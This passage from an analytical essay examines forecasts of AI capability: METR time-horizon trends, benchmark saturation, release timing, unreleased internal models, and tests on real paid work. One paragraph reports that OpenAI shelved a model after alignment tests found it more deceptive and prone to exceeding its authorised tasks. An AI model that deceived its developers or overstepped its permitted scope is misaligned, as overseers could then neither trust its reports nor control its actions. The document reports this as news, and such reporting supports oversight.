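The last column of the table is the horizon after a year, H × 2^(12/D), where H is the current horizon in hours and D is the doubling time in months. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, 27 hours becomes about 272, or nearly seven 40-hour work weeks. If it doubles every seven months, 27 hours becomes about 89, or a little over two work weeks.

Whether that difference matters depends on the claim. Suppose someone says that by November 2027 AI will be able to complete, half the time, a self-contained software project that takes a skilled person a month, or about 170 hours. The horizon reaches that length in September 2027 at the fast rate, which would make the claim true, and in June 2028 at the slow rate, which would make it false. At either rate, the same claim would be true for two-week projects (80 hours) and false for six-month projects.

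Which rate to use depends partly on why progress sped up. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model practises tasks and learns from a score. Companies at first used little of their computing power for it, so they could increase that amount very quickly. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing power. METR's November 2026 figure matches the post's rate, so the slowdown had not appeared by then, but the forecast also covers 2027.

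The past data do not determine the shape of the curve either. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four plausible growth curves to METR's results. All four fit the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Epoch AI also could not determine a growth rate, because several curves that bend upwards predicted almost as well as its two straight lines. The 272 hours is therefore not an upper limit, even if the measurements are completely accurate.

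Many people doubt these extrapolations, and they question the starting point first. The top of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, 66 hours, is 12.5 times the bottom, a difference of about 3.6 doublings. That is about 13 months of progress on the fast trend, which doubles every 3.6 months, and more than two years if doubling takes seven months. So the uncertainty about what the model could do when METR tested it was as large as the progress the fast trend predicts for a year. Extending both ends of the interval by twelve months at the fast rate gives a range of about 53 to 665 hours.

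Opus 4.6's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, also had a wide interval. *How to game the METR plot* gives it as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a factor of about 11. The trend line is more reliable than any single model's estimate because it draws on all the record-setting models. But predicting whether next year's best system can do a particular piece of work requires knowing the level as well as the slope.

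### Too few hard tasks

METR can estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time only if it has plenty of tasks that the model fails. When the model succeeds at nearly everything, many curves fit the results, and some cross 50% at 10 hours while others cross at 60. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning that the best models score so near the top that their scores no longer distinguish them.

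METR had anticipated this problem. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, so it had to build longer ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the first expansion, which increased the total from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the intervals for the models of January 2026, but Opus 4.6 came out afterward. Of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours that Cotra counted, it solved four reliably and never solved five, and the upper end of its interval depended heavily on those five.

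Human completion times are also least reliable for long tasks. Paying several engineers to spend a week each on a test problem is expensive, so METR often estimates how long such a task would take a person without timing anyone. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the human times in METR's full task set are estimates of this kind. Errors in these times make the fitted curve flatter than the true one. When a model's 50% point lies beyond most of the tasks, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, which makes the model look better than it is.

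METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for errors in the human times might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. The note also reports results without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, since a company could have trained its models on them. At the 50% level, this changes little for most models, but it cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, mainly because the model did very well on the public RE-Bench tasks. METR thinks those scores are genuine.

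As models approach the limit of what the tasks can measure, statistical choices that once made little difference begin to affect the estimates. METR had made a mistake with regularisation, a setting that keeps the fitted values from becoming extreme. According to METR's note, fixing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older models. Because the mistake affected recent models more, it changed the slope of the trend as well as its level.

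If horizons double every 3.6 months and the true horizon is 30% lower than the published one, the published trend reaches any given horizon a little under two months too early. If the true horizon is 60% lower, the trend is almost five months early. An error of either size could decide a claim with a 12-month deadline, but it would be too small to vindicate a prediction that AI could not do a given kind of task within five years.

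### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to check whether a model's software fixes work. The best score rose by about 26 points in 2025, to 80.9%. It can't rise that much again in 2026, because another 26 points would put it at 107%.

Forecasters usually deal with this by extending the logarithm of the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) instead of the score. A forecast made this way never reaches 100%, and the same rate of progress gives about 94% for the end of 2026. That is a sensible number, but it depends on the forecaster's choice of scale, and the scores provide little evidence about which scale is right. On METR's chart the choice is less obvious because hours have no upper limit.

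Neither number has a useful outcome to compare with. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, which can make their scores too high, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which makes scores too low.

The second fault may also explain why the score stopped near 81%, which had puzzled Epoch AI. If some of the remaining problems reject correct answers, no model can get close to 100% without cheating, and 81% is closer to the highest achievable score than it looks. The AI Digest respondents who expected 88% may have been partly right about how much the models would improve but failed to account for the faulty problems. Someone using the benchmark to predict what will happen to programmers would have concluded from the plateau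 that progress had slowed, in a year when METR's time horizon grew faster than before.

### What happens when the tasks change

When a benchmark saturates, its maintainers replace it with a harder one, and forecasters have to connect the old results to the new ones. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audits how well the public record allows this. It covers 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions up to 12 August 2026. One test uses the seven systems with results on both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's tasks.

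If version 1.1 had only made every horizon longer or shorter by the same percentage, a doubling on version 1.0 would also be a doubling on version 1.1. Plotting the new results against the old on logarithmic scales would then give a line with a slope of 1. Costa found a slope of 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so one doubling on version 1.0 corresponded on average to about 1.2 doublings on version 1.1.

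This makes the trend steeper without any change in the models. If the slope held for every model on METR's chart, a doubling time of seven months on the old tasks would become about 5.8 months on the new ones. That is less than half of the change from seven months to 3.6, so the new tasks alone do not explain the speed-up. Greenblatt had also measured a faster pace in 2025, before METR revised the tasks. The revised task set may well be the better measure, since it has more long tasks.

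Dropping any one of the seven systems leaves the slope between 1.126 and 1.275, so no single system produces the result. But Costa calculates that a comparison of seven systems can reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 systems with results on both versions, and companies and testers rarely run that many old models on a new test.

Costa also compared MMLU with its harder replacement, MMLU-Pro, using six systems tested on both. The slope was 0.976 on the log-odds scale, as though scores on the two tests changed at about the same rate, but 1.984 on a logarithmic scale. MMLU-Pro has different questions and more answer options, so there is no reason to expect a simple conversion between the two.

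Doubling times calculated from METR's published estimates depend heavily on the starting point. METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February 2026 and the best public models at up to 27 hours in November. That is 1.2 doublings in nine months, or a doubling time of almost eight months, which looks like a sharp slowdown. Starting from the one hour of March 2025 instead gives 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or about 4.2 months each. METR's own figure is 3.6 months. The three disagree because METR changed the tasks twice and because the true February value could have been anywhere from half to five times the estimate. METR's remedy is to rerun older models on the new tasks, as it did with 14 of them for version 1.1, but people who copy numbers from old announcements can't do this.

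There is a lack of independent checks, too. Of the 71 benchmark results, experiments and similar measurements in Costa's audit, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. Counting sources by their share of the evidence, the record is worth about 1.85 equally sized sources, even though 16 appear in it at least once. If METR's tasks are unrepresentative in some way, few other long-running measurements exist that could reveal it. (Costa notes that this is a problem with the field, and that METR's openness about its method made the audit possible.)

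Another way to forecast would be to extrapolate the computing power that companies use in training instead of test scores. Costa could not check whether this works because only seven of the 62 systems have both an estimate of their training compute and a METR horizon. The closed models released in 2026 matter most for next year's forecast, but their developers disclose the least about them, and none of those in the audit has a compute estimate.

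### What survives reanalysis

Two reanalyses from late 2026 help separate the reliable parts of METR's chart from the doubtful ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) treated the human completion times as uncertain, whereas METR treats each one as a known number. In every version of the analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, which is at most about 11 days for a doubling time of 3.6 months.

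The horizons themselves moved much more. If all the human times are off by about as much as skilled people differ from one another, the horizons shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and including the failed ones raises the horizons by 28–47%.

If every estimate of how long a task takes humans is too short by the same factor, then every AI time horizon is too short by that factor. On a logarithmic scale, the trend line is too low but has the same slope, so the forecast date for reaching a given level is off by a fixed number of doublings. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which is a little over four months at the fast rate and more than eight at the slow one. The faster AI progresses, the less an error in the level changes the forecast date.

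An error in METR's task-length estimates that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler describes a possible error of this kind, which nobody outside METR can test. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, they would have finished faster than an average professional, and the longest tasks would look shorter than they are. The best models' time horizons would then be longer than METR reports, and the doubling time would be shorter. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data.

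METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models, Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line assumption with a spline, a curve that can bend where the data require it. They then tested both versions on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. The spline predicted the models' successes and failures better on all 12 measures.

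The curve is close to straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In that range, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI than shorter ones. Once a model can do two-minute tasks, it can soon do half-hour ones, so going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the corrected horizons for models in this range fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

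None of this undermines the finding that AI has improved quickly. When Nguyen and Fithian ranked the models by a general measure of ability that didn't use hours, the result was almost identical to METR's chart after rescaling. They think METR may have been measuring ability well but reporting it in units that don't quite fit.

A forecast in hours depends on whether the straight line continues past about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks then available. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it must. Another flat stretch could take the horizon from 50 hours to 500 even if the models improved little, and a steep one could keep it near 50 for a year even if they kept improving. METR has since added longer tasks, but 272 hours is still about ten times the best measured horizon.

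Transformer's critic makes a broader objection. METR's defenders point out that other benchmarks show similar trends, but the critic replies in a follow-up that those benchmarks share METR's faults: many of their human completion times are guesses, their tasks are unrealistic in the same ways, and AI companies train their models heavily on all of them. If so, agreement between the trends is weaker evidence than it seems. ErnestScribbler's checks show that the doubling time is reliable for the kind of work METR measures, but they don't answer this objection because they reanalyse the same tasks.

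### Work that is hard to check

The kind of work METR tests is well suited to AI training, because reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt and a computer can produce one by running a program or checking a sum. Reinforcement learning is much harder to apply to work whose success is vague or takes months to become clear. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics, and it warns that other work may not have sped up as much. The fourth measure, a coding test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not concentrated on in training. Epoch AI adds that it has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change.

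The time horizon may not be a meaningful measure for much office work. It assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian report that this holds well for METR's software tasks as a whole, but that METR found only a weak relationship when it applied the method to video understanding. A 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which they also cite, found a weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If a two-hour accounting task is no harder for AI than a ten-minute one, a two-hour horizon is little help in judging which parts of accounting AI can do.

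A review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, suggests asking instead whether a task's result can be reliably tested. If it can, the reviewer is sure that within five years some model will succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a month. Real software work often has no reliable test, and mistakes in it can have consequences.

METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers graded the designs. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR rates the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models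 a year earlier.

METR's assessment of a single model shows the same contrast. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers. This qualitative judgement relied mainly on one task, along with what Anthropic told METR. METR also thought it unlikely, though it was uncertain, that the model could fully automate AI research. Others have compared such test results with work inside companies. Naam (2026), an energy and technology writer, finds much shorter horizons there in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

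There is therefore very little data from which to predict when AI will be able to do a job that consists largely of judgement. The grades "clearly below" and "borderline above" are a year apart on a scale without units, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind METR's update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

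## Release dates and unreleased models

METR's trend line rises a little every day, but the best public score stays flat until a company releases a better model, and then it jumps. This is because the best public score on any date is the highest score among the models released by then. The timing of a jump can decide whether a forecast for a fixed date succeeds, as it did in 2022, when Minerva set a record on MATH on the last day of the forecast period.

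Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 2.5 months after Claude Opus 4.5, as Cotra points out, and the longest time horizon more than doubled. If Anthropic had needed another month of testing, the best public models at the end of February would have been OpenAI's, which METR put at about six and a half hours, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. A forecast that predicted exactly how good Opus 4.6 would be would then have missed by almost a factor of two because of a delay of a few weeks.

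A delay is more likely to matter when record-setting models come out close together. If one comes out every 75 days and a launch slips by two weeks, the best public score is lower than it would have been on 14 of those 75 days. A deadline picked at random has about a one-in-five chance of falling on one of those 14 days.

### A year of releases

The table lists some of the main releases by Anthropic and OpenAI since November 2025. OpenAI publishes a dated list of its releases, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) is the source for the launch of those two models. The dates of the Opus models from May onward and of GPT-6 Astra come from *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), a count of the year's models by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The date in the last row comes from Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026).

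| Date | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 2.5 months after Opus 4.5 |
| 28 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 57 days after Opus 4.8 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 days after Opus 5 |
| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 19 days after GPT-6 Astra |
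| 29 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 days after GPT-6 Sol |
| 26 October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra | 27 days after GPT-6.1 Sol |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 48 days after Opus 5.5 |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 75 days after GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI released new models on five dates in those 75 days, but most were cheaper models not meant to beat Astra. It described GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, as having nearly Astra's intelligence at a fifth of the price. The two Astra models came out 75 days apart, about the same gap as between the two Opus models a year earlier.

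Release counts therefore make the frontier look busier than it is. 新智元 counted 14 flagship models from the two companies in the first 265 days of 2026, or one every 19 days, and at least 28 more from ten Chinese developers. Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second. But its Opus models still came out about two months apart, so the average probably fell because Anthropic was releasing more kinds of model.

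People also extrapolate from release counts. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, shared a chart in which the two companies' average gap between releases shrank from 73 days in 2023 to 18 in 2026, and said that at this rate there would be a new model every day by early 2027. But the gap in the chart halves about every 18 months, and at that rate it would reach one day in the early 2030s.

More frequent releases make it easier to forecast for a fixed date if the extra models set records. With a doubling time of 3.6 months and record-setting models 75 days apart, each one raises the horizon by a factor of about 1.6. If they are 19 days apart, the factor is about 1.13, so missing one release hardly matters.

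Having several companies at the frontier also makes a forecast less sensitive to delays at any one of them. In September, according to TechRadar's *I also want to feel the frontier*, some Gemini users were starting to think that Google's Gemini Pro 4 would never come out. Its absence would have hurt a forecast about Google's best model but not one about the best model from any company. The companies don't choose their release dates independently, though. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters*, describes OpenAI's two releases on 22 September as a reply to Anthropic's on the same day.

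Even the release date can be ambiguous. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. Hall (2026) reports in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that Business and Pro customers started getting it a day later. OpenAI dates the worldwide launch of GPT-6 in ChatGPT to 7 October, 34 days after the announcement. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to approved organisations, while everyone can use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

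The best publicly available model can also be withdrawn. *The AI Model the Government Pulled 3 Days After Launch* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that the US government pulled Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch in June. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions that government directives had forced earlier Fable and Mythos models off the market. A forecast of the best model that customers can use on a given date has to allow for withdrawals, while a forecast of the best model released by that date does not.

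### An announcement in the middle of a survey

A model that nobody outside the company can use yet may already exceed a forecast. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, about three weeks into AI Digest's survey, and released it the following April. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3's reported FrontierMath score was already above what the earlier respondents had expected for the end of 2025. OpenAI must have had some version of o3 when the survey opened, so its staff may already have known that those forecasts were too low.

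In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that o3 scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. The organisers refused to count this score because OpenAI had let the model try each problem five times and kept the best attempt. They accepted only single attempts, because a programmer at work can't see the hidden tests and choose the answer that passes. The best score under their rule that December was 62%. OpenAI had also paid for the creation of FrontierMath and could see all but 50 of its problems and solutions.

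### What outsiders cannot see

An unreleased model is one that a company has built and may use itself but has not offered to the public. Anthropic's engineers used Fable 5.2 before its release to complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and the model wrote a machine-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Outside evaluators sometimes get early access too. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before OpenAI released it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

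The clearest public sign of how much an unreleased model can do came from mathematics. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026) that OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by such a model on 6 October 2026, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, which means it made progress on about 9% of them.

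Existing mathematics benchmarks could not have shown forecasters how far ahead a stronger model was. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model released a month earlier scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so that benchmark was saturated.

Outsiders also rarely know how much computing power companies use in training. Costa found no estimate for 19 of the 27 closed systems in the audit. The effect on forecasts became obvious in April and May 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored far above the trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* examines why. If Anthropic had trained an unusually large model, the jump might not repeat, and progress would fall back towards its old pace. The post's guess of about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations would put Mythos on the long-run trend, but its author found no reliable figures for recent models.

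Companies also decide which results to publish. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR had read. The central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was accurate, but readers would probably have imagined a smaller number.

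### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and got a closer look than any outsider had before. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and headcount. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and that METR limits the claim to well-specified tasks.

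The published evidence comes mostly from a single measure, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR thinks the 1.4 figure may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other companies tune their models more heavily to benchmarks.

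Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see one big step at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data well. His best guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently.

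These differences become large when they compound over a year. Suppose that time horizons used to double every six months, roughly Greenblatt's figure for 2024, and that their growth has sped up by the same factor as growth on the index. Horizons would grow fourfold a year at the old pace, eightfold at 1.5 times that pace, and 16-fold at twice that pace. METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace would give growth of about sixfold to 64-fold a year.

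Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help competitors. METR lists the kinds of evidence it saw but could not describe. It thinks AI is behind perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, which counts against the idea that Anthropic just built bigger models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to unreleased models.

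METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November but assesses the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. METR agrees with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they would have doubled slightly more than once between the two dates.

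In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much more productive researchers would have to be for the pace of progress to double. She now works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from growth in computing power and partly from better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If the total doubles from two units to four and computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three times as much as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the labour needed is higher still. Cotra roughly estimates that AI makes each researcher about ten times as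 productive. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12 times.

The exact figure depends on assumptions that nobody has tested well, such as the square root. But a modest-sounding number for overall progress can require a very large change in how people work. Outsiders had not expected even the modest number. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and several forecasters moved their forecast dates earlier after METR's report.

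*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track figures such as how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes to computing instead of people. Governments would collect the sensitive figures in confidence and could publish totals for the whole industry, which would show forecasters a trend without revealing any one company's figures.

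### What an internal lead is worth

If a company's best internal model is *L* months ahead of the best public one, and horizons double every *D* months, the internal horizon is 2^(*L*/*D*) times the public one. The table applies this to the 27-hour horizon METR reported for public models in November 2026.

| Internal lead | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | 1.14 times (31 hours) | 1.07 times (29 hours) |
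| Three months | 1.8 times (48 hours) | 1.3 times (36 hours) |
| Six months | 3.2 times (86 hours) | 1.8 times (49 hours) |

Nobody outside the companies knows which row is right. The three-week row comes from dprkay, who noticed that two of the internal models on METR's chart have the same dates as public ones and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the current rate. He thinks the internal and public models are different versions of the same underlying models. A three-week lead hardly matters, but the chart doesn't show how far ahead a company's newest unreleased model is at a given time, and the mathematics manuscripts suggest that some leads are longer.

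If public models always trail internal ones by six months, the public trend already includes that delay, so extending it forecasts next year's public models just as well as if there were no delay. The forecast goes wrong when the delay changes. If companies cut it from six months to three during the year, the public horizon ends the year 1.8 times higher than the trend predicts, and if the delay grows by three months, the horizon ends up lower by the same factor.

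People inside AI companies have an advantage as forecasters because they can use models before release. Someone who has used a model six months ahead of the public frontier is in effect making a six-month forecast when everyone else is making a twelve-month one. This is a reason to take executives' predictions about capability more seriously, even though they are vague. But executives also have products to sell, and readers can't tell which of their statements are based on unreleased models.

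AI companies and their customers also differ in computing power, which the table leaves out. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. The same model can do more when it makes many attempts at once, so a company could be well ahead of its customers even on the day it releases its best model.

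### Delayed releases

Companies sometimes hold models back. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

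A count of releases would have shown no pause, because OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol the next day and Terra in October. Its next Astra model, GPT-6.2, came in November. Willison (2026) compares it directly with GPT-6 Astra in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, since there was no Astra model in between. The new Astra that customers expected in October came 17 to 47 days late, depending on the day OpenAI had planned. The delay barely affected forecasts for the end of the year, but a forecast for 31 October that relied on OpenAI's schedule would have been wrong. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases, so more delays are likely.

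Governments could also cause delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training, and would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would apply to work inside the company, so customers might still get the stronger model on time and see a delay only in the release of its successor.

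At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a single delay of 60 to 90 days would leave the horizon 1.5 to 1.8 times lower than it would have been. If the rule applied to three generations of models in a year and all progress stopped during each wait, annual growth would fall from about tenfold to between 1.8-fold and 3.2-fold. That is an upper limit on the slowdown, since researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. The proposal also has powerful opponents, including David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

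None of the benchmark trends in the previous section includes a delay of this kind, because no such law existed when the models came out. Anyone who extends the trends through 2027 is assuming there won't be one.

### Released products and jobs

Most workers compete only with AI that their employer can buy. An accounting firm can't replace a bookkeeper with a model that OpenAI uses only internally, so unreleased models are little help in judging whether AI is taking bookkeepers' jobs this year. They are more useful for judging claims about next year, when the public may have something similar. Someone who cites the faults of today's products to argue that AI won't be able to keep books by the end of 2027 may be describing models that their makers have already surpassed.

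Customers also care about price, so a release can matter even when capability barely improves. Rojas reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. An employer that had found the older model good enough but too expensive might adopt the new one, though a chart of the best scores would show only a small gain.

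AI researchers are an exception, because their employers do use unreleased models. If Cotra is right, they are also the workers whom AI has sped up most. Yet Anthropic has not needed fewer of them so far. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring as a cause of the faster progress, and one of them considered it the main one. Few other employers could use ten times as much of what their staff produce, so Anthropic's experience is weak evidence about accountants.

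Mathematicians are a different exception. OpenAI kept its model private but published the results, so the model affected people who had been working on those 372 problems even though they couldn't use it. A company could do the same in a commercial field, for example by selling finished software or legal research while keeping the model that produced it. Workers in that field would then compete with a model that did not appear on any list of releases.

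## Tests and experiments on real work

An accounting firm considering giving its bookkeeping to a model needs to know how often the model will produce usable books. Benchmark scores don't show this. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* says in its abstract that the real-world meaning of benchmark performance "remains unclear". Better evidence comes from tests built on paid work, randomised trials, and AI companies' records of what their own staff hand over to AI.

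### Two tests of paid work

A work-sample test gives AI a piece of real paid work and judges the output as a client or employer would. OpenAI published a well-known one, GDPval, in September 2025. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers, turned work from their own jobs into its 1,320 tasks. A typical task comes with reference files, takes a professional about seven hours and produces a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Another professional from the same occupation compares a person's version with a model's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie.

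At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, and GPT-5 won or tied 38.8%. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

A month after GDPval came out, Mazeika, Gatti, Menghini and colleagues (2025) published *Remote Labor Index*, a joint project of the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. They collected 240 completed freelance projects and gave AI agents the original briefs and input files. Evaluators compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

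| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | One well-specified task, about 7 hours on average | A whole project, 29 hours on average (median 11.5) |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Video, 3D models, audio, architectural drawings, games |
| What counts as success | At least as good as a professional's version | A reasonable client would accept it |
| GPT-5's score in autumn 2025 | 38.8% | 1.7% |

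Project length explains part of the difference. An average freelance project is about as long as four GDPval tasks. If GPT-5 had a 38.8% chance of getting each of four such pieces right, it would get all four right about 2% of the time, close to its actual score. But half the projects took 11.5 hours or less, and the same calculation gives about 21% for an 11.5-hour project, so length alone can't explain why GPT-5 failed nearly all the projects.

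The kind of work probably matters more. Language models are much better at writing a legal memo than at editing a video or building a 3D model, and the freelance projects include a lot of video and 3D work. GDPval's prompts also supply most of the information that a new employee would have to ask for. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI tested it on a version with less context in the prompts.

In late 2025, someone could have cited a model's GDPval results to argue that AI was close to replacing office workers, or the same model's Remote Labor Index results to argue the opposite. Both sets of figures were correct. A bookkeeper's monthly summary resembles a GDPval task, while closing a client's books, which includes finding the missing receipts, is more like the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, although neither test lets the AI ask the client questions. GDPval also counts wins and losses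 without measuring how bad a loss is, and an employer might prefer a slightly worse worker who never makes a disastrous mistake.

### Changes that a maintainer would merge

The maintainers of a software project review each proposed change, called a pull request or PR, and decide whether to merge it into the program. SWE-bench Verified replaced their judgement with automated tests. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, a note METR published in March 2026, found that maintainers who reviewed AI-written changes would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. The models were from 2024 and 2025, so the exact share is out of date.

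*FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, grades AI-written changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in the comparison Anthropic published when it released the model in November.

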